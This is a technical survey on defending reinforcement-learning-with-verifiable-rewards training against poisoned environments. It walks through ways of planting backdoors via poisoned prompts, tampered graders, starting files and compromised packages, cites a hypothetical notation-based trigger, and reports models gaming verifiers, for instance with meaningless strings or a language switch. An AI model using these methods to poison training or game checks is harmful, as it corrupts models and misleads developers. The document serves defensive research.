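# Narrowing the Solution Space as a Defense Against Poisoned Training Environments: Canonical Answers, Minimal Edits, Allowlists and Normalization

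## What is an unchecked degree of freedom, and how can it be removed?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a task, a program called the verifier scores the attempt, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. The verifier can itself be a model. The model being trained is called the policy, a term for its probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes three common kinds of verifier. Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests or hand a proof to proof-checking software. The third kind is a language model acting as judge.

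An unchecked degree of freedom is a choice the model can make either way without changing the verifier's intended verdict. Such choices exist because a verifier examines only part of what the model writes. A math checker grades the final answer and ignores the reasoning. Unit tests call a function and compare its results with expected values, but they don't check its quote marks, its loops or, usually, its choice of libraries. Most of these choices are harmless, but they become a security problem when an attacker has tampered with the training material and can use them to teach the model an unwanted habit. Developers can add checks, or they can remove the choice by requiring a fixed answer format, penalizing unnecessary code changes, restricting the software packages a model may use, or rewriting outputs into a standard form before grading.

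### How a free choice becomes a habit

Much RLVR work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, the verifier gives each one a reward *r* (usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and the method computes an advantage for each output *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

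If two of the eight outputs in a group pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing output about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. If all the outputs in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change these probabilities.

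Training applies a single advantage to the whole output, so a correct calculation and an irrelevant remark beside it are reinforced equally. Training favors such remarks only if they correlate with reward. For example, if four of eight programs pass, passing programs might get an advantage of +1 and failing ones −1. If two passing and two failing programs contain a while loop, their advantages cancel. If three passing programs and one failing program contain one, the average advantage of programs with while loops is +0.5, and training favors while loops even though the verifier doesn't check for them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls this average the pattern's conditional advantage when the rewards come from a correct verifier. An attacker can therefore exploit an unchecked choice only by making one of the options correlate with reward.

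*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that rewarding correct work can teach a model an unwanted habit. It studied decentralized GRPO, in which several computers write outputs for shared training and exchange them as text. One in four participants was malicious and submitted correct solutions to school mathematics problems with the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning. Because the answers were correct, these outputs earned full reward. Within about 40 training iterations, nearly all the outputs of the honest participants' models contained the phrase. In a programming version, the malicious solutions imported a library that the attacker might own, and the honest participants' models came to include the import in over half of their outputs. The models were small (1.5 billion parameters in the main runs), and the attacker wrote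 outputs directly, which someone who has only tampered with a training task cannot do.

Reinforcement learning also settles free choices when nobody is attacking. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on a mixture of datasets with distinct answer formats, then trained them with a reward that depended only on the final answer. A 150-million-parameter model moved to a single format within the first pass over the data. In most runs the model settled on the most accurate format, but in one it settled on a less accurate format and performed worse. Another model, pretrained on a single dataset, began with a mixture of quote marks around its docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions) and ended with one consistent style. Convergence is not always this complete. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports models that learned to use different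 strategies for different types of problem. This may be just as useful to an attacker, since a backdoor also makes a model's behavior depend on the kind of input it receives.

### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Poison is material that an attacker places in training data or a training environment to give the model a behavior its developer does not want. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary evaluations tend to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A planted behavior's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it appears.

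A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted one that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents sufficed for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though this was only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The experiments covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers), so the figure does not carry over to RLVR. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through GRPO with 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, without changing the verifier.

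### What an attacker may control

An environment is a training task together with everything needed to run and score it: the prompt, files, tools, reference answer and verifier. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that environments often arrive as Docker containers, which are sealed bundles of software that run the same way on any machine. Specialized startups, and data vendors such as Mercor and Surge, sell environments to AI laboratories, typically for $200 to $2,000 a task. A laboratory that buys them trains on material written by outsiders, who themselves rely on contractors and public software.

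The attacker in this threat model controls one or more parts of an environment but cannot access the developer's training code or the model's weights.

| Part under the attacker's control | What it lets the attacker influence |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The request itself, including extra instructions, worked examples and any trigger |
| Reference answer | Which answer earns the reward and, where matching is strict, in which notation |
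| Tests or grader | Which outputs pass, including outputs with a feature that has nothing to do with the task |
| Starting files | What the model reads and imitates as it works: code style, helper functions, comments, tool descriptions |
| Installed packages | What code runs when the model or the tests load a library, and which libraries work at all |

Guo and colleagues' attack shows how much an attacker can do by controlling the prompt. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary checkable problem with a harmful request and set a rule for when the model should comply or refuse. In the worked examples, refusals ended immediately, without answering the checkable problem, so a model that followed the pattern could earn the reward only by complying. The verifier correctly compared the mathematical answer with the key, but no check covered the harmful text beside it. Guo and colleagues trained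 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, on mathematics data that included the poisoned prompts and measured an attack success rate of 67.1%, compared with 15.6% after training on clean data alone. Benchmark accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

Errors in reference answers are common even without an attacker, which makes a deliberate one easier to hide. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark. An attacker who controls the grader has even more power. In arithmetic training runs, Egashira and colleagues altered a correct verifier so that it also rewarded any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy stalled below the normal level. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary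 number, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. Alternating the faulty verifier with a correct one usually restored the arithmetic, but the model still included the word. These experiments simulated accidental errors, but an attacker who can edit the grader can make the same change.

The evidence for starting files is less direct. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes "environment poisoning", in which a tool that looked like an ordinary compliance logger contained malicious instructions. A strong model followed them while generating example data, and a smaller model acquired the behavior through supervised fine-tuning on those examples. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies classical reinforcement learning agents, such as a small wheeled robot, and shows that an attacker who controls only the simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards. Neither result involves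 a language model trained by RLVR on tampered files.

Attackers already use packages for other purposes. In March 2026 someone published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling many language models through one interface. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that one version ran its malicious code as soon as a user installed it, without any program importing the library. Mercor, which sells training environments, confirmed a security incident tied to the packages, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported another round of malicious LiteLLM packages in October. The March code stole credentials rather than poisoning a model, but code that runs at installation could also edit a test file, or make one library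 fail so that solutions using its rival score better, and that would supply the correlation an attacker needs.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO with rule-based rewards essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because the method uses no outside labels showing which of two answers people prefer. This is correct about preference labels, but it does not rule out any of the five routes in the table.

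### The accepted set and equivalent outputs

For a prompt *x* and a verifier *V*, the accepted set is the set of all outputs that pass:

*A*(*x*) = { *y* : *V*(*x*, *y*) = 1 }

Egashira and colleagues distinguish *V* from an ideal verifier *V*\*, which always returns the reward the developer intended. An incorrect output that *V* accepts is a false positive, and a correct output that it rejects is a false negative. False positives can be common. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

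Removing every false positive would still leave a large accepted set, because most tasks have many correct outputs. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "there's probably many solutions that pass the unit tests." Two outputs are equivalent when the developer has no reason to care which one the model produces. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equivalent answers to most questions, and so are two programs that do the same thing, one with a for loop and the other with a while loop. A developer can group the accepted set into classes of equivalent outputs and choose one member of each class, the canonical form, to represent the rest.

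It is hard to decide what counts as equivalent. Even in mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. Equivalence also depends on what is being checked. Unit tests treat two functions as interchangeable if they return the same values on every input, but a security reviewer would not if one of them loads a package from an unknown author.

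### Counting the choices

Take a short Python function that downloads a list of prices and returns the largest. Suppose the model faces five independent style choices, each with two options:

- single or double quote marks
- tabs or spaces for indentation
- spaces around operators, or none
- a for loop or a while loop
- an early return for an empty list, or an if-else block

Suppose also that any of three libraries can do the download. The tests then accept 2⁵ × 3 = 96 versions of the function. That is log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits of information, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

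A code formatter, which rewrites layout to a fixed standard, can settle the quote marks, indentation and spacing. That leaves 2² × 3 = 12 versions, or 3.6 bits. Allowing only one of the three libraries then leaves 4 versions, or 2 bits. These figures are upper limits, since a model that already writes for loops 95% of the time has only about 0.3 bits of variation in that choice.

The count measures how much freedom one output has, but an attacker needs only one bit to teach a habit, provided the model makes that choice the same way across thousands of samples. If every rewarded solution in a poisoned set of tasks uses a while loop, the model can learn to use while loops, however few other choices remain. If the loops appear only in tasks that mention a certain company, the habit can become a backdoor.

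Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, offer evidence that a model can learn from the variation a formatter leaves in code. They built triggers from rare but equivalent ways of writing code, such as a while loop in place of a for loop or `i+=1` in place of `i++`, and chose forms that the popular formatters Black and Prettier do not change. Attack success rates often exceeded 90%. The experiments used supervised training of code models, with the triggers in the model's input. They therefore show that models can learn to detect such small differences, but not how easily RLVR would make a model produce them.

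Bits also don't measure harm. The choice among three libraries is about 1.6 bits and the choice of quote marks is 1 bit, but a library under an attacker's control can run any code on the user's machine. A developer with limited time should first remove the choices with serious consequences, even if removing others would lower the bit count faster.

### Adding a check or removing the choice

The usual response to a weak verifier is to improve it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists realistic faults, such as a verifier that accepts the first number in a response or one that ignores duplicate keys in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It recommends looking for such faults before training by fuzzing, which means testing the verifier on many odd inputs. Fixing these faults is worthwhile because it removes false positives, but it does not affect choices among correct outputs,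 where the verifier already returns the intended verdict.

A developer can also add a check for those choices, but only after thinking of the behavior to look for. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a language-model judge on strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives per training run dropped from 655 to 42, but another search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi also find that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier error against only one kind of error.

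A developer who narrows the solution space by permitting only one download library does not need to know which of the others an attacker favors, or why. The rule excludes unknown malicious packages as well as known ones. Blagoev and colleagues' own filters, based on token probabilities or on a language-model judge, stopped every attack except one that taught models to write needlessly long solutions, since a long malicious solution looks much like a long honest one. They concluded that a length limit suited to the task would work there; developers can apply one without having to tell malicious solutions from honest ones.

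The developer still has to decide which choices to close, and an attacker who knows the rules can use one that remains open. Narrowing also rejects some correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, in which 38.5% were correct, most often with an unexpected language, format or notation. These false negatives tend to harm training less than false positives do. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier reject correct answers that contained a common mathematical formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and reached nearly its usual accuracy. This is also direct, though small-scale, evidence that a reward can close a free choice. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, however, natural false negatives lowered final accuracy by a few points. A model may also satisfy a rule in an unintended way. When a verifier rejected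 English, one model answered in Chinese, and another padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them.

### Four ways to narrow

The four defenses act at different places in the training loop, and two of them restrict what the model may output. A required answer format allows only one way of writing the result, such as a fully reduced fraction inside a fixed pair of tags. A dependency allowlist limits a program to a fixed list of packages. Developers can enforce either rule by blocking forbidden tokens or installations while the model is working, or by withholding the reward afterwards. Blocking is stricter, because a model that only loses reward can still break the rule.

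A smallest-change rule for code edits changes the reward by scoring a patch lower if it alters more of the program than the repair requires. Normalization changes the grader's input, using a fixed procedure to rewrite each output toward its canonical form before scoring. However, the training update still reinforces the tokens the model originally wrote.

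## How do required answer formats work, and where do they go wrong?

Required answer formats in mathematics usually have the model put its result inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around its contents. A short program can then find the answer at the end of several pages of reasoning. Some formats also prescribe the notation, but a checker that enforces it rejects some correct answers, and accepting them all leaves the notation open.

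### From the prompt to the reward

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, every prompt told the model to reason step by step and "put your final answer within \boxed{}". A parser finds the box in the model's output and copies its contents. A normalizer then rewrites the copied text toward a canonical form. It might delete spaces, dollar signs and a final period, and replace LaTeX's several fraction commands with a single one. Finally, an equivalence test compares the result with the reference answer, and the model earns the reward if they match.

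Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined an equivalence test with three steps. The test first compares the two strings character by character. If they differ, it converts both to numbers and accepts a small relative difference. If that check is inconclusive, it passes both expressions to SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half, and three outputs contain the boxed answers `\frac{1}{2}`, `0.5` and `1/2`. The string comparison accepts `\frac{1}{2}` and rejects the other two. The numeric comparison then accepts `0.5`, because both sides equal 0.5, and `1/2` passes once a later step carries out the division. A checker that only compared strings would reward only `\frac{1}{2}`, leaving the model no choice of format. The lenient checker accepts all three forms, which gives the model about 1.6 bits of choice.

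If a grader accepts only answers in the same notation as the reference, an attacker who writes the reference answers could plant a backdoor by using decimals for problems that mention a certain company and fractions for all others. This attack is hypothetical, and switching to decimals is harmless in itself. A good equivalence test would prevent it by rewarding both notations on every problem.

### Making only one string correct

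Developers can avoid the trade-off by changing the question. In *DAPO* (2025), Qiying Yu and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system whose training problems all have integer answers. They had collected problems from the web and competition sites, but the answers included formulas and expressions, and it was hard to write rules that would parse them all. They therefore required integer answers, as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) does, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 problems.

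A language model extracted the form of the original answer, rewrote the problem, solved the new version and gave an integer. One original problem asks for the smallest possible *x* if *x*² + *y*² − 22*x* − 16*y* + 113 = 0, with the reference answer 11 − 2√6. The new version states that the answer has the form *k* − *m*√*n*, where *k*, *m* and *n* are integers, and asks for *k* + *m* + *n*, so the new reference is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. A checker only has to compare two integers, and an attacker who supplies the reference can still choose its value but can no longer choose how it is written.

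The original reference answer in this example is wrong. Completing the squares gives (*x* − 11)² + (*y* − 8)² = 72, so the smallest *x* is 11 − 6√2. By coincidence, 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so the converted reference is correct, but only because the conversion gives the right and wrong answers the same sum. The checker accepts any of the 153 ordered triples of positive integers that add up to 19.

The new question also has more than one defensible answer. Because 6√2 equals 3√8, 2√18 and √72, the sum could be 19, 22, 31 or 84. AIME problems usually prevent this by requiring that *n* not be divisible by the square of any prime, but the rewritten problem asks only for integers. A solver who leaves the root as √72 would be rewarded on the original problem, given a good equivalence test, but not on the rewritten one. The integer answer still depends on a canonical form, which the question itself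 now has to specify.

Developers can also keep only the problems that already have integer answers. *ReDiPPO* (2026) trains on the DAPO problems and 40,188 integer-answer problems from DeepMath-103K, about two-fifths of that collection. This selection avoids badly rewritten questions but discards every problem without an integer answer.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

The wide range of acceptance rates that Gupta and Joshi quote for four checker configurations comes from Xin's audit. Xin began with 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from existing mathematics datasets. She applied 43 transformations in 14 categories. Most changed how an answer looked without changing its value, so any rejection counted as an error without anyone having to judge it. Others changed the value, to test whether the checkers would reject wrong answers. The audit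 produced 307,420 verdicts, and Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of transformation it is claimed to handle.

Two of the four configurations came from the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. Its default setting, which looks for LaTeX, accepted 79.9% of the rewrites. Its setting for plain expressions accepted 53.8%, and the two settings gave different results on 49.9% of the pairs. A string normalizer derived from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted 95.2%. The three-step test accepted 87.3%. It wrongly rejected none of the equivalent rewrites but crashed on the remaining 12.7%, and the model still loses its reward if the training program scores a crash as 0.

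The table gives the share of equivalent rewrites that each of three of the configurations rejected. An asterisk marks a kind of rewrite outside the checker's stated scope. Xin did not count rejections of these as errors.

| Kind of rewrite | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain expressions | String normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Square roots | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |
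| Set notation | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3 | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a period or line break followed. Most of the errors Xin found are easy to fix, although Hugging Face's earlier guidance had attributed such errors to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The string normalizer also rejected 25.4% of rewrites that switched between fractions and decimals, and Math-Verify's plain setting rejected 19.1%.

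Putting the answer in a box separates it from the period at the end of a sentence, but the parser must remove the box before comparing answers. When Xin left the box on, acceptance fell to 75.1% for Math-Verify's default setting, 8.0% for its plain setting and zero for the string normalizer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the answer extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

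Xin's percentages measure how checkers perform, and she trained no model. Her transformations also add stray line breaks more often than real models do. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-step test moved slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

The 38.5% error figure that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *TinyV*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), and is based on answers that a model actually wrote. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They collected the answers that contained the required box but that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected. They counted an answer as wrongly rejected only if two language models both judged it correct. They reviewed 200 of these wrongly rejected answers by hand and found one mistake.

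The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers. The checker probably rejected a much smaller share of all correct answers, since it rejected only a minority of the model's answers.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label the models' answers, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with human ones. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three popular rule-based checkers had recall between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the checker and the dataset. Almost every answer the checkers accepted was correct. On a general science dataset that included physics and finance, recall was 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47, so two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers.

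Cleaning up the formatting would not have made some of the rejected mathematics answers match the reference. One model gave *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for *n* choose 4. Another gave 45° where the reference was π/4. Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the models became stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

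Whether two answers are equivalent can even depend on the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that 1 + 3.14 is wrong when a problem requires the exact answer, 1 + π, but acceptable when it asks for a rounded value. Their system learns such conventions from a checker's past mistakes and turns them into small programs where possible, and otherwise into instructions for a language model. It averaged 93.05% accuracy on four tests of verifiers, compared with 65.8% for Math-Verify and 57.4% for exact string matching.

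### Why not let a model judge?

A language model can recognize many equivalent answers that rules miss, and using one to check answers often improves training. Huang and colleagues had a small model re-examine every answer that a rule-based checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, versus 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Xu and colleagues built a similar second-stage judge, TinyV, and saw average gains of two to three points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that using a strong model as the verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check.

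Model judges, however, bring back false positives. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge for the task, its accuracy on a fixed test set rose, but the policy then learned to get outputs accepted that were just a single `{` or long stretches of meaningless text. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

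For a developer worried about poison, the best argument for a narrow format is that a few lines of code can check integer answers, which leaves very little to exploit and removes the need for another model's judgment. But the choice of problems affects what the policy learns. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a dataset with easily checked answers scored 53.0% on 250 questions with hard-to-check answers. Training on harder-to-check problems raised this to 58.6%, even with the same error-prone checker. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

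### An off-by-one error that passes

Rule-based checkers accept few wrong answers, but Xin found one systematic exception. The numeric step of the three-step test accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* when

|*a* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ 0.0001

The checker accepts an answer if its relative error is at most 0.0001. If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 passes because its error is exactly 0.0001, but an answer of 10,000 to a reference of 9,999 fails because its error, 1/9,999, is slightly larger. For a reference of 1,000,000, the checker accepts any integer within 100, for a total of 201 answers.

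Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The three-step test accepted every one whose reference answer was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, so its 16.0% error rate is just the share of references that large in the sample. The other three configurations rejected all 1,287.

A tolerance this small can still affect training. Egashira and colleagues trained a small instruction-tuned model on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that accepted near misses. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the same as in Xin's audit, the model's true accuracy stalled, and at every larger tolerance they tried, it eventually fell. Near misses are unusually easy on this task because a model can get the leading digits of a sum right and the last ones wrong, and contest problems offer fewer such opportunities. A simple fix is for the grader to compare integers exactly and allow a tolerance only where the question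 asks for a rounded value. Otherwise an attacker could get wrong answers accepted just by supplying tasks with large answers, without changing the grader.

### A format rule trains the policy

A checker that rejects correct answers trains the model to avoid them. Suppose four outputs in a group of eight are correct, two written as fractions and two as decimals. If the checker accepts only fractions, the two correct fractions get a positive advantage, while the correct decimals get the same negative advantage as the four wrong answers. The update makes the fractions more likely and the decimals less likely, along with the reasoning that preceded each.

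If the rule is consistent and the policy already follows it some of the time, the policy adapts. The loss in accuracy can be small. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected answers containing the LaTeX command that opens a displayed equation, one model finished at 85.2% accuracy instead of 85.6%, and another at 93.0% instead of 93.5%. Under the reverse rule, which required the command for any reward, the first model finished at 85.1%, but the second finished at 84.6%, almost nine points below its normal level. A required format can therefore reduce some models' accuracy even on simple arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi mention another adaptation, in which a policy learned to append a box because Math-Verify looked for one.

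This adaptation makes a required format useful as a defense, but a developer who adopts a format, or buys an environment that comes with one, is also choosing a behavior to train. Rules that the checker enforces by accident shape the model's behavior as strongly as deliberate ones.

Natural checker errors are harder for a model to learn to avoid, because they don't follow one rule. When Xu and colleagues trained models on difficult problems with Prime Verifier, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the outputs on average, and the rate stayed high throughout training. Early on, it found no correct output for about half of the problems, while the language-model judges found none for 35%. So for about 15% of problems, the model had produced at least one correct answer, but every reward in the group was 0 and it learned nothing from them.

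These failures tend to occur together on the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's errors on eight outputs for the same problem, though some of this may reflect the problem's difficulty. If a reference answer uses awkward notation, the checker is likely to reject every correct attempt, leaving the group with no example of an accepted format for the policy to learn from.

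*MiroMind-M1* (2025) suggests that wrongly rejected answers can also teach a model to reason inefficiently. The project improved its mathematics verifier and produced a 32-billion-parameter model whose correct answers were shorter than those of a comparable model, Skywork-OR1. But the two models differed in more than their verifiers, so this is only weak evidence that the improved verifier made the answers shorter.

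### Guessing in a small answer space

Multiple-choice questions are the most restrictive required format. The answer is a single letter, so the model doesn't have to choose between writing 1/2 and 0.5. But a blind guess is right 25% of the time on a four-option question, compared with 0.1% of the time when the answer is an integer from 000 to 999. In a group of eight blind guesses, the chance that at least one earns the reward is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, for the four-option question and 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, for the integer.

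This changes what a correct answer lets a grader infer. Suppose that a share *p* of the outputs contains sound reasoning, which always reaches the right answer, and that the others guess correctly with probability *g*. The probability that a rewarded output contains sound reasoning is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

If 20% of all outputs reason soundly, the share of passing outputs that do is 50% for the four-option question and 99.6% for the integer. On a hard problem, where only 2% of all outputs reason soundly, that share falls to about 7.5% for the four-option question but stays at about 95% for the integer. Training still favors sound reasoning in both cases, since sound reasoning passes more often than guessing, but with four options many of the outputs it reinforces are lucky guesses.

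Several developers have avoided the format for this reason. According to Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, the teams behind the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either dropped multiple-choice questions or turned them into open ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues argue that the number of options matters less than this suggests. They write the probability that flawed reasoning still ends in the right choice as

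(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, *λ* is the weight of pure guessing, and *s* is how strongly the model prefers the right option despite its flawed reasoning, for example because the other options are obviously wrong. If *λ* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, raising the number of options from four to ten lowers the probability only from 42.5% to 35%.

To test this, they trained two models on questions with two options and varied how tempting the wrong one was. On a ten-option test, the models scored 49.4% and 39.9% after training with the least tempting wrong option, and 53.2% and 47.0% after training with the most tempting one, chosen by the model's own past errors. The number of options mattered mainly when it differed between training and testing. Models did best on tests with the same number of options they had trained on, so the policy had also adapted to this feature of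 the format.

The same formula applies to integers, where 0.1% understates the chance of a correct guess. Answers are not spread evenly from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses small numbers will be right more often than one that guesses at random. Flawed reasoning can also lead to the right integer. In the DAPO example, a solver who swaps the 2 and the 6 still arrives at 19.

A correct answer, even one the model could not have guessed, is evidence only that the model found some way to reach it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) accordingly treats correct reasoning and a correct answer as separate variables. In *DAPO*, an output could be up to 20,480 tokens long, with only a few taken up by the integer at the end. A planted phrase anywhere in the rest would not change the reward.

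## What does a required format cost in reasoning and in range of tasks?

A developer who wants to close more choices than a boxed answer does can require a format for the whole output, such as JSON with a fixed list of fields. This can make a model less accurate, and some tasks have no answer that fits a fixed format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss of accuracy as

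format tax = free-form performance − performance in the required format

A format concerns only presentation, so ideally requiring one would not reduce performance. Most of the evidence comes from researchers prompting a finished model on ordinary benchmarks and comparing its scores. RLVR would also train the model to use the format, which could shrink any loss, though Egashira and colleagues' experiments with a required formatting command suggest that not every model adapts well.

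### Enforcing a format token by token

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, or enforce it with grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are well formed. Before the model writes each token, the decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1. If *h* is the text so far and *v* is a possible next token, the new probability is

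*q*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*v* | *h*) × valid(*v*, *h*) / *Z*(*h*)

Here *p* is the model's own probability, valid(*v*, *h*) is 1 if the grammar allows *v* after *h* and 0 otherwise, and *Z*(*h*) is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens.

Constrained decoding keeps the output well formed, but it also changes how often the model gives each valid answer, because the decoder checks only whether the next token is allowed. Suppose the grammar accepts only a single digit. In 90% of cases the model starts with 1, but it stops there only 1% of the time and almost always continues to 1/2. In the other 10% it starts with 3, and it stops there 90% of the time. Without a constraint, the model writes a bare 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a bare 3 with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so about 91% of its valid answers are 3. The constrained decoder accepts the 1 and then blocks the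 slash, so 90% of its answers are 1.

A decoder without this distortion would keep the model's own proportions among valid outputs. For a whole output *y*, that means

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × valid(*y*)

Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so researchers have developed approximations. They assumed that masking tokens one at a time causes most of the format tax, and Lee and colleagues set out to test that assumption.

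### Asking costs more than enforcing

Lee and colleagues gave ten models the same tasks in free form and in four formats: JSON, LaTeX, XML (which wraps each part of a document in named tags) and Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists). They tested reasoning with 500 competition problems from MATH-500, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. They also used 500 writing tasks from WritingBench and had a language model judge the responses. Because broken formatting can make a correct answer look wrong, they also extracted answers from malformed outputs.

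The table gives each model's average accuracy on the three reasoning benchmarks with free-form answers, and the change in percentage points when the prompt included a format instruction. The first six models have open weights, and the other four are available only as online services.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
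| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Every open model lost accuracy on average. Among 144 combinations of open model, task, format and decoding method, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 showed a significant gain. The losses were most consistent in mathematics, while most differences on the science questions were not significant. The open models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

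Lee and colleagues kept the prompt constant and switched enforcement on and off to separate the two possible causes. Asking for the format lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. A better decoder can therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Enforcement also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. This matters for a defense because a format does little to narrow the model's choices if the model fails to follow it almost half the time.

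Writing quality scores also fell when the prompt asked for LaTeX, by between 4.8 and 15.7 points across the five models Lee and colleagues tested. Most of the loss remained when they removed the markup before judging, so the judge was not just reacting to the LaTeX code.

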